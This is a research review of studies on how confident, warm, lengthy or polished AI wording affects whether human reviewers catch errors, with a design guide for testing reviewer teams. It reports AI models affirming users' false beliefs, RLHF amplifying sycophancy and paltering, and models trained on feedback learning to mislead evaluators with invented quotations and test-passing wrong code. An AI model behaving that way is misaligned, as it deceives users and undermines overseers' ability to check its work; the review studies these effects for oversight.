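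The first version suggests that false alarms did fall. For wrong verdicts, confident wording reduced reports of errors by an average of 10.3 points across the four kinds of explanation. If reports fell by no more than about 10 points for each kind of flaw, they must have fallen by at least about 10 points for flawless explanations too. This suggests that confident wording mainly raised the threshold for flagging errors, as in outcome A of the earlier example, but this inference depends on the groups being equal in size and on taking the 10-point limit literally.

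The overall effect of tone is also uncertain. With about 267 people per tone, a simple comparison of 47.0% and 40.5% gives a p-value of about 0.13. Park and colleagues used a more sensitive regression that accounts for the scenario, the verdict and the kind of flaw, and they describe the effects they report as significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The benefit of hedging is less clear, because hedged wording had the highest rate of reported errors in the revised paper, at 50.4%, but a slightly lower rate than neutral wording in the first version.

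Confident wording also makes claims stronger, but that probably doesn't explain why people reported fewer errors in the confident versions. A false claim is more clearly wrong when it is stronger, so people should have reported more errors in those versions.

### Earlier evidence on assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2023 with much weaker models. In one experiment, they varied how cautious or authoritative the answers were, had crowdworkers mark factual errors, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

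| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers reported fewer. Crowdworkers flagged errors in 57% as many cautious answers as the researchers did, but in only 9% as many assertive ones. The two groups may have flagged different answers, so these ratios don't show what share of the answers flagged by the researchers the crowdworkers also caught.

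The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time. They received £0.60 for each pair of answers and earned a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Tone may matter less to a reviewer who has time to look things up.

The instruction to be assertive also changed what the models wrote. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by adding words of certainty to finished explanations. Hosking and colleagues checked only about 60 answers in each style, including refusals, so their percentages correspond to roughly 14 wrong assertive answers and 6 wrong cautious ones. They knew what the experiment was testing when they checked the answers, and they acknowledge that their ratings may be biased.

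Even if the figures are accurate, a higher threshold for flagging answers could explain them on its own. For example, suppose crowdworkers flagged 20% of wrong answers and 5.3% of right ones when the style was cautious, and 6% and 1% when it was assertive. These rates would reproduce the totals in the table, with sensitivity (d′) at about 0.77 in both styles. Other combinations would imply a loss of sensitivity, and it isn't possible to tell from the published totals which is right.

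Complex language had much less effect than assertive language. Crowdworkers marked 5.1% of simply worded answers and 4.4% of complex ones as factually wrong, while the researchers marked 25.0% and 18.6%. These results give little support to the idea that impressive vocabulary hides errors, or that simple wording hides them by making an answer easier to read.

### When a confident tone carries information

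Confident wording can help readers if a model uses it mainly when its answers are right. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people. Participants saw a question and an AI's explanation of its answer, then estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, which users don't normally see.

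People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. Their judgments also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. The researchers then varied how certain the explanations sounded. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that explanations sounded unsure when the answer was likely to be wrong, people's estimates became more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

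Changing the wording alone improved participants' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Most participants lacked the knowledge to answer the multiple-choice questions, so they could use the wording as evidence they didn't otherwise have. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, by contrast, tone was unrelated to accuracy because every explanation, flawed or not, appeared in all three tones. Reviewers who let such a tone affect how readily they accept a claim will be too lenient with errors that are stated confidently and will doubt correct statements too much when they are hedged.

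Language models have not been good at matching their wording to their certainty. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge political statements that professional fact-checkers had already rated, then compared the model's internal certainty with how assertive its explanations sounded. The two were only weakly related, and the explanations often sounded much too sure when internal certainty was low. Newer models may do better, but reviewers should treat a model's confident wording as evidence of accuracy only after tests show that its confident sentences are right more often than its hesitant ones.

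Readers largely agree on how certain an answer sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), speakers of several languages sorted GPT-4o's answers by how certain they sounded, and another person agreed with the assigned category 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the language. The study concludes that people rely too much on overconfident models across languages, but over-reliance alone does not establish that confident wording makes people worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

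### Length, grammar and factual errors

Long answers can look thorough, and people may value that more than accuracy. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying length, the number and seriousness of factual errors, and the quality of the English. One answer to a question about stress gave sensible advice in broken English, while another recommended ten cups of coffee a day in fluent English.

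The long answers had about 100 words and the short ones about 50. The researchers showed the answers in pairs to 377 crowdworkers, who chose the better one or called a tie. Twenty people described in the paper as experts judged a small sample of the same pairs. The researchers then scored each type of answer with Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side will beat the other.

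| Type of answer | Crowd rating | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Long, with several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |

The crowd gave long answers with major errors a higher rating (1025) than short correct ones (970). At that gap, the long answer would win about 58% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The experts rated the short correct answers higher, at 1029 against 892, which means these would win about 69% of the time.

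The crowd may have rated short answers low because longer ones can be more useful, so those ratings alone don't show that it missed the errors. Comparing long correct answers with long wrong ones avoids this problem. Based on the crowd's ratings, the correct answer would win only 59% of the time, compared with 83% based on the experts' ratings. The crowd's rating of a correct answer fell by 121 points when the answer was cut to half its length, by 76 when it was given bad grammar, and by only 66 when it was filled with major errors.

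The experts' advantage may have come as much from care as from knowledge. They needed at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not expertise in the subjects of the questions, and the researchers chose questions that most people could answer. The expert ratings are also much less precise because the experts made only 200 comparisons, or about three for each pair of answer types. Each type's rating therefore depends heavily on how it did against all the others.

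Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of an AI's explanations separately from how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were no more accurate. This supports the idea that length itself is persuasive, but if length raises confidence in right and wrong answers equally, it would only make readers more lenient, not worse at telling the two apart. Hosking and colleagues found that raters judging overall quality preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem.

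Readers may also miss an error more easily when a longer text surrounds it with true statements. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied how people judge whether AI summaries are faithful to the original document. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. They suspected that people instead accept a summary when most of it is right. Someone who averaged across sentences would give a three-sentence summary with one wrong sentence a score of 0.67, and might well accept it.

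To test this, they had five language models score every sentence in four existing collections of summaries. They then checked whether people's overall verdicts were closer to the average sentence score or the lowest one. The average was closer for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

The researchers also looked at summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had found at least one bad sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the passed summaries, depending on the collection. The researchers checked 78 of the flagged sentences by hand and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. People had therefore passed summaries with real errors, although some of these errors were stray website text rather than false claims.

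The results don't show that people miss more errors in longer texts. The collection with the longest summaries (about eight sentences each) gave only mixed evidence of averaging, while the 40% figure came from the collection with the shortest (about two). The collections also differed in many other ways, and nobody varied length within them. The study does give a reason to ask reviewers to judge each claim separately, because when they judge the whole text at once, good sentences can make up for a bad one.

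### Articulate answers to programming questions

Programming is a more practical test because users can often see the consequences of wrong answers. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers and judged 77% to be wordier than the human ones. The free version of ChatGPT at the time used GPT-3.5.

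They then asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with those from Stack Overflow. The programmers overlooked incorrect information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time, and preferred its answers 35% of the time. In interviews, programmers who had preferred a wrong answer often said it was comprehensive and well expressed. The researchers also point to ChatGPT's politeness, since replies on Stack Overflow can be rude.

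These explanations are plausible, but the study did not isolate the effect of style. The two sets of answers had different authors and differed in length, content and accuracy as well as style, and people often don't know what influenced their judgments. To find out whether articulate writing caused programmers to miss errors, the researchers would have needed to show them the same wrong answer in ChatGPT's style and in the website's blunter style.

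Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, describe a similar problem among people evaluating several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. They also confused separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. But the tasks and evaluation forms both changed each round, so the study can't separate the effect of fluent writing from any effects of harder questions, tiredness or the new forms.

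### Finished documents and visible checking

The AI Fluency Index, Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude, has a much larger sample but even less control over what people saw. Users whose conversations produced documents, code or interactive tools were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), to point out missing context (by 5.2 points) and to question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points).

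These users were 14.7 points more likely to state their goal clearly and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format, so they were not careless in general. They also asked for changes more often. In the sample as a whole, people who asked for changes were much more likely to question Claude's reasoning, so one might have expected more checking in these conversations. This makes the drop in checking more striking, but it does not show that polish caused it.

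One reason polish may not explain the 3.7-point gap in fact-checking in Anthropic's data is that people ask for different things when they want a document or a tool. Suppose users check facts in 12% of conversations on factual subjects and 4% of all others, however polished the output is. If factual subjects make up 60% of ordinary conversations but only 14% of those that produce finished work, the overall rates of checking will be 8.8% and 5.1%. The gap is again 3.7 points, even though polish has no effect in this example.

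Users who gave detailed instructions at the start may also have received better work and had less to question. More fundamentally, the study compared conversations that produced finished work with those that did not, which does not measure polish. Some of the finished work may have looked rough, and many ordinary answers have tidy headings and clean prose.

A fairer test would show people the same text, with the same errors, as a finished document, as plain text and as a chat reply. None of these studies did this, so they provide little evidence about the effect of layout or conversational format. Park and colleagues kept the format the same in every condition, and the answers that Kabir and colleagues compared differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of format.

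Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury (2026), in *Eclipsing Expertise*, propose a more direct experiment on polished writing. Experts would receive AI advice in more or less fluent language, with the same analysis and the same planted logical error in each version. The researchers expect eloquent wording to make experts less vigilant, but the abstract, published at the 2026 Americas Conference on Information Systems, gives no results. It also doesn't mention a version without the error, so the experiment may have the same limitation as the one on emotionally worded fallacies, which counted misses but not false alarms.

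## How training for tone changes the errors there are to find

Experiments with planted flaws put the same flaws in every tone, so they can measure only how many of them readers miss. But when a company makes its chatbot friendlier, the chatbot may also start making more errors. The number that slip past a checker depends on both:

undetected errors = errors made × share missed

A warmer chatbot could therefore mislead more people even if they check its answers as well as they did before.

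### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, made five language models warmer and counted how often they then gave wrong answers. The models ranged from the small open model Llama-8b to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the replies more warmly without changing their meaning or facts. They used the rewrites for supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model to write more like a set of examples.

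The original and warm versions of each model then answered the same questions in their own words. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers compared a sample of its marks with human ones. The warm versions made more errors than the originals on all four tests.

| Test | Rise in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
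| Conspiracy theories and disinformation (MASK) | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, from between 4% and 35%. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, and the university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), describes the warm models as up to 30% less accurate. These figures are well above the average for any of the four tests and probably come from particular models and conditions. For an ordinary question, 7.43 points is the better estimate.

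The researchers also added a sentence about the user's feelings or situation to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm versions and the originals grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. When the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap shrank to 5.24 points.

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on maths problems and a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm answers were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors to 6.99 points.

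In the most informative check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the larger models on the same conversations, but with replies rewritten to be cold in tone: direct, concise and unemotional. The change in error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. The cold versions made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones in 79% of the comparisons, so retraining on these conversations does not have to make a model less accurate.

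### Agreement with false beliefs

Warm models also made more errors when the user stated a false belief. In an example from Rocher and colleagues, a user asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and added that they thought he did. The original model said no, he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model called the idea an "intriguing piece of history" and said declassified documents supported it.

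Ibrahim and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as affirming what users say they believe. To measure this, they asked each question with and without a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. Questions the model gets wrong anyway count equally in both conditions, so any rise in errors must come from the suggestion. With a wrong suggestion, warm versions had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

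Other studies use "sycophancy" for different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreement with false facts, support for a user's political views, endorsement of what the user did in a personal conflict, and failure to question how the user describes a situation. Only the first is necessarily a factual error. The study compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one and gave both the same instructions on tone, so agreement and friendliness can in principle be separated. Users may still find them hard to tell apart, since *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire for rating AI replies, found a link between how empathetic and how sycophantic the replies seemed.

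Sycophancy appears before warmth training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Even base models, which have learned only to predict text, shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. They largely kept their own answer when a user simply objected to it, but every version with further training gave up its answer more often than its base model did. Warmth training therefore probably strengthens a tendency that chatbots already have, which would explain why false suggestions also raised the error rates of the original models in the Oxford study.

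A sycophantic error is also unusually hard for the user to catch. Someone who already thinks that Hitler reached Argentina has no reason to doubt an answer that confirms it. A reviewer who doesn't share the belief is more likely to catch the error.

### Whether warmth or retraining causes the errors

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that retraining itself causes much of the decline that earlier work attributed to warmth. Long, casual conversations are very different from exam questions, so training a model on them may make it worse at exams whatever the tone. To measure this effect, they fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on three versions of the same 15,870 conversations. One version kept the original replies, and another made them all warm. The third matched the tone to the context: direct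 for factual questions, firm for corrections, professional for medical and other high-stakes topics, and warm for personal troubles.

The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the three models, calculated from the published scores on three tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used.

| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to context |
|---|---|---|---|
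| TruthfulQA | −7 | −6 | −5 |
| TriviaQA | −7 | −7 | −8 |
| MedQA | −5 | −5 | −4 |

On average, training on the original replies did as much harm as training on warm ones, but the results varied by model. On TriviaQA, the warm versions of two models lost 4 points more than the versions trained on original replies, while the warm version of the third lost 9 points less. Comparing only the warm versions with the untrained models would have made warmth seem responsible for losses that also occurred without it.

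This result seems to contradict the cold-tone control, in which retraining did little or no harm. Shi and colleagues were responding to a preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which already included that control for two models. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, more intensive training settings and much smaller models than the cold-tone control. They also trained on the original replies, whereas the control used replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound cold.

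Each control has a limitation. The cold-tone control compares two tones, so it can't isolate the effect of retraining on accuracy. If retraining raised the error rate and a blunt, concise style lowered it, the cold models would look no less accurate than the originals. The same-data control does measure the effect of retraining, but Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for TruthfulQA and MedQA, which give a warm model little room to soften an answer. The warm models in the Oxford study also mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice questions but lost accuracy when they answered freely.

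The reply provides even less evidence about false beliefs, where warmth did more harm. Shi and colleagues measured sycophancy with questions about philosophy, politics and research, on which people reasonably disagree. All the models chose the user's opinion at least 93% of the time both before and after training on the conversations, so warmth could hardly have made them more agreeable.

Shi and colleagues also tested instructions without any retraining, and here warmth did lower accuracy in some cases. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to write like a close and supportive friend, using the instructions from the Oxford study, its score fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA, losses that retraining can't explain. When they told it to be warm only about emotional matters, the scores rose to 80% and 62%. With the warm instructions, GPT-4o-mini lost only one point on TruthfulQA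 and two on MedQA, and Llama's maths score rose sharply, so the effect depends on the model and the task. The selective instructions also told the model never to sacrifice accuracy and to correct wrong assumptions, which may have helped more than the change of tone.

Matching tone to context gave mixed results in training too. In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely. Both the warm and the matched versions stayed within 4 points of the untrained models on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA. But on a measure of honesty under pressure to spread disinformation, the warm versions lost between 9 and 23 points, and all three models did better with matched tone. Training for the matched versions also included correcting users firmly, so it differed in content as well as tone. The experiment had no version trained with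 an unaltered tone, so it can't show how much of the drop in honesty came from warmth.

Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to questions and found no consistent sign that this lowered the scores of models trained to be warm more than those of models without that training. On one set of medical problems, emotional sentences lowered scores in five of six cases, including for models without warmth training. The score of the Llama model without that training fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering.

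Based on the two studies, warmth probably makes some models err more often, especially when they have to correct a user. The size of the increase is uncertain, and fine-tuning a small model may reduce its accuracy as much through the retraining itself as through the added warmth.

### How human feedback rewards agreement

Developers often shape tone indirectly, by training a model on ratings from people, who may prefer agreeable answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out mathematically when such training makes a model more sycophantic. In the idealised version of the training, a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward model's score for it and β is how strongly the training favours high scores.

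Suppose a model confirms a user's false belief in 30% of its replies and corrects it in the rest. If the reward model scores every confirming reply 0.5 higher than every correcting one, and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of confirmation by e^0.5, or 1.65. The share of confirming replies rises to 41%, or to 54% if β is 2. If correcting replies scored higher, the same training would reduce sycophancy, so the outcome depends on what the raters reward. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement.

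Training of this kind can also make a model's language more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on human feedback, the share of a model's replies that got the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

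### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

Training on human feedback could also increase the share of errors that people miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check answers from models before and after this training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. They had three minutes and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

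The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. The general one was trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and the task-specific one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
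|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' performance on the tasks, but evaluators approved their answers more often. Evaluators don't seem to have put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, up from 540).

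The results for the general reward suggest that the evaluators' sensitivity (d′) also fell. The model was right about half the time both before and after training. That accuracy and the evaluators' error rates together imply that d′ fell from about 0.5 to about 0.1. The estimate is rough because Wen and colleagues calculated the share of wrong answers accepted only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong. But greater leniency alone should not bring d′ so close to zero.

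Training changed what the models wrote as well as how they wrote it, so this result can't be attributed to tone. Before training, a model might start out defending one answer and end up defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to spot. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented quotations and statistics more convincing. The programs contained almost no prose that could carry a tone. They became more tangled after training, and wrong ones more often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote, which were much like the tests the models had been rewarded for passing.

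Later work also casts doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were given none of the story. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

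Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy barely rose above chance, though it did not fall as the reward increased. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether wrong answers from the corrected model would be harder to catch. They also did not retrain the programming model, although the code had cut off roughly a third of its problem descriptions.

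The original researchers defend both choices in a response published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer account of the critique. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that real raters rarely have time to check a long document. The experiment is therefore best read as showing what can happen when neither the model nor the reward has access to the facts. It gives a poor estimate of how much standard training affects people's ability to catch errors.

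### Separating errors made from errors missed

An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a model that writes plainly gives 10 wrong answers in 100, and a reviewer misses half of them. Suppose warmth training then adds 7.4 wrong answers, the average rise in the Oxford study, and the warm tone raises the share missed from 50% to 57%, a change about as large as the drop in reported errors that Park and colleagues found with confident wording. The reviewer would now miss about 10 wrong answers instead of 5.

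| Case | Wrong answers | Share missed | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Poorer detection only | 10 | 57% | 5.7 |
| More errors only | 17.4 | 50% | 8.7 |
| Both | 17.4 | 57% | 9.9 |

The number of missed errors almost doubles, from 5 to 9.9. Of the 4.9 additional missed errors, 3.7 would occur even if the reviewer caught the same share of errors as before, and 0.7 would occur even if the model made only as many errors as before. The remaining 0.5 occurs because the reviewer also misses a larger share of the new errors.

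The division depends on which model the warm one is compared with. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that, for small models, retraining in any tone might have produced the same 7.4 extra errors. If so, readers would miss 8.7 errors from a plain model retrained the same way, and warmth would account only for the rise from 8.7 to 9.9.

The calculation also assumes that new errors are as easy to catch as old ones. If all 7.4 new errors confirmed something the user already believed, and the user missed 90% of them and half of the original 10, about 11.7 errors would go unnoticed. Rewriting the answers in plain words before review might reduce the share missed, but all 17.4 answers would still be wrong.

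## How to test whether tone affects a team of reviewers

Most of the published experiments used crowdworkers, students or volunteers, so a team that checks AI output can't assume its own reviewers would respond to tone the same way. The team can find out by giving them text with the same errors written in different tones and counting how many errors they catch in each.

### Writing the test items

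The team starts with about 40 factual claims from the reviewers' usual subject. Two people, working separately, check each claim against good sources and drop any on which the sources disagree. The team then writes a true and a false version of each claim, such as "water boils at a lower temperature at altitude" and "water boils at a higher temperature at altitude", and puts each version into a short answer in which everything else is true.

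Pairing true and false versions of the same item means reviewers can't tell which is true from the topic alone. Fort and Shulman used different statements for their true and false items, and all four of their statements about conspiracies were false, so a participant could get those right just by distrusting conspiracy theories.

Next, the team writes each answer in four tones: plain, warm, confident, and both warm and confident. This is a factorial design, meaning it combines every level of one feature with every level of the other. Half the versions are warm and half are confident, so the team can use the same judgments to test both features. A third feature, such as polish, would double the number of versions, so it is better left for a second test.

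Warmth can go in the sentences around the claim, so the claim itself doesn't change. The plain version then needs a few neutral sentences to match the length. Confidence is harder to add without changing the meaning. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), an audit of AI reviewers, changed "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods" and counted the result as a planted error. Carelessly rewriting a true item to sound confident could make it false in the same way. The safest approach is to use claims that are simply true or false and add phrases such as "without doubt", instead of removing a "may" that limits the claim.

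Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should then read the versions in random order, list the factual claims and hedges in each, and rate how hard the key claim would be to check. If the lists or ratings differ between tones, the team rewrites the item. Park and colleagues had two annotators check 120 of their altered explanations. The annotators found the intended flaw in 95.8% of them and an unintended flaw in 3.3%. To check tone, Park and colleagues compared length and counted hedges and words of certainty. These measures can't establish that readers would take the same claims from each version, so a person should list the claims.

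Finally, a few people who won't take part in the test check the plain versions for errors, and the team drops errors that nearly everyone catches or nearly everyone misses. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) graded planted errors in scientific papers from subtle to blatant, and almost every AI system it tested caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. The team can use the same grading to give human reviewers errors that range in difficulty.

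### Assigning versions and recording judgments

Each reviewer judges each of the 40 claims once. The team divides the claims into four blocks and rotates the tones among four groups of reviewers.

| Reviewers | Claims 1–10 | Claims 11–20 | Claims 21–30 | Claims 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Plain | Warm | Confident | Both |
| Group 2 | Warm | Confident | Both | Plain |
| Group 3 | Confident | Both | Plain | Warm |
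| Group 4 | Both | Plain | Warm | Confident |

Each block has five false claims and five true ones, and these are swapped for half of each group. Every reviewer therefore judges 20 false and 20 true items, with 10 of each in a warm tone. The answers appear in random order so that tiredness affects all tones equally.

Park and colleagues showed each of their 800 participants only one explanation, so that earlier items couldn't influence anyone's answer. Twenty reviewers judging 40 items each would also provide 800 judgments, but they might notice that the tone keeps changing. The team should ask them at the end what they thought the test was about.

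For each answer, the team records which sentence the reviewer flagged, if any, how sure they were, how long they took and which sources they opened. The sentence matters because a reviewer can flag a false answer for the wrong reason. Park and colleagues asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, so a participant who missed the planted flaw but objected to a sound step still counted as having detected it. With paired versions, only a flag on the key sentence counts as a hit or a false alarm. The team counts flags on other sentences separately.

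### Testing for a change in sensitivity

The first results to look at are the hit rate and false-alarm rate for each tone. A statistical model can then show whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. For warmth, a suitable logistic model is:

log odds of a flag = b₀ + b₁ × false + b₂ × warm + b₃ × (false × warm) + reviewer + item

Here "false" is +½ for a false item and −½ for a true one, and "warm" is +½ for a warm answer and −½ for any other. The reviewer term accounts for some people flagging more than others, and the item term accounts for some claims attracting more doubt whatever the tone. The full analysis adds matching terms for confidence.

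The coefficient b₁ measures how well reviewers tell false items from true ones, averaged over the tones. A negative b₂ means that reviewers flag fewer items when the answer is warm. The interaction, b₃, measures the change in sensitivity by comparing warmth's effect on false items with its effect on true ones. The table applies the model to the two outcomes in the earlier worked example, where hits fell from 70% to 55%.

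| | b₂ (readiness to flag) | b₃ (sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome A: false alarms fall from 20% to 10% | −0.73 | +0.16 |
| Outcome B: false alarms stay at 20% | −0.32 | −0.65 |

A negative b₂, like a rise in the threshold c, indicates leniency only if sensitivity has held steady, meaning here that b₃ is close to zero. The ½ coding also matters, because if the team coded true items as 0 and false ones as 1, b₂ would describe the effect of warmth on true items alone.

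Park and colleagues fitted a similar model. Their results table gives an overall coefficient of −0.49 for confident wording but no equivalent of b₃.

Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, explain how to fit such models and provide the code. They use a probit model, which replaces log odds with positions on the bell curve, so that b₁ is d′ and b₃ is the change in d′. They advise against calculating d′ separately for each reviewer. If a reviewer catches all 10 false items in one tone, the hit rate is 100% and d′ is undefined, and the usual corrections distort the result. A mixed model avoids this problem by estimating all the reviewers and items together. *Analyzing Binary Judgments* compared the approaches on 20 data sets about repetition and belief, and mixed models gave steadier and more cautious estimates.

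The model can predict reviewers' confidence ratings instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* used this approach with 200 students who rated how certain they were that words were spelled correctly. As in the yes-or-no model, a difference between groups meant a different threshold, and an interaction between group and whether the word was misspelled meant a different ability to spot errors.

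### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose the team wants to detect a fall in the hit rate from 47% to 40.5%, the same drop that Park and colleagues found in reported errors with confident wording. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

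The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With p₁ = 0.47 and p₂ = 0.405, the numerator is 3.86 and the denominator is 0.0042, so the team needs about 910 judgments of false items for each tone.

This assumes that the judgments are independent, but judgments by the same reviewer tend to be alike. The usual correction, given in *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*, multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of judgments per reviewer and ICC is the correlation between them. If each reviewer judges 20 false items and the ICC is 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95. The team would need about 1,780 judgments in each tone, or 178 reviewers across both tones.

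That multiplier applies when each reviewer sees only one tone. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, show that the multiplier is 1 − ICC, here 0.95, when every group of related observations is split evenly between the two conditions. The rotation in the table above gives each reviewer both tones equally often, so differences in strictness between reviewers cancel out. It would need only 87 reviewers.

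The saving is smaller if tone affects some reviewers more than others. Vierron and Giraudeau derived their result for measurements on a continuous scale, so it is only approximate for yes-or-no flags. A team with pilot data can get a better estimate by simulating the whole experiment many times, as Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021) explain in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*. Without pilot data, a team can use the multiplier of 1.95 to be cautious.

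Testing for a change in sensitivity takes more judgments because both the hit rates and the false-alarm rates vary by chance. The table gives the approximate numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting each change. Its last column assumes the rotated design with 10 false and 10 true items per reviewer in each tone.

| Change to detect | False items judged per tone | True items judged per tone | Reviewers |
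|---|---|---|---|
| Hits fall from 47% to 40.5% | 910 | n/a | 87 |
| The same fall as a loss of sensitivity, with false alarms steady at 15.5% | 2,240 | 2,240 | 213 |
| A fall of 0.4 in d′, as in outcome B | 365 | 365 | 35 |

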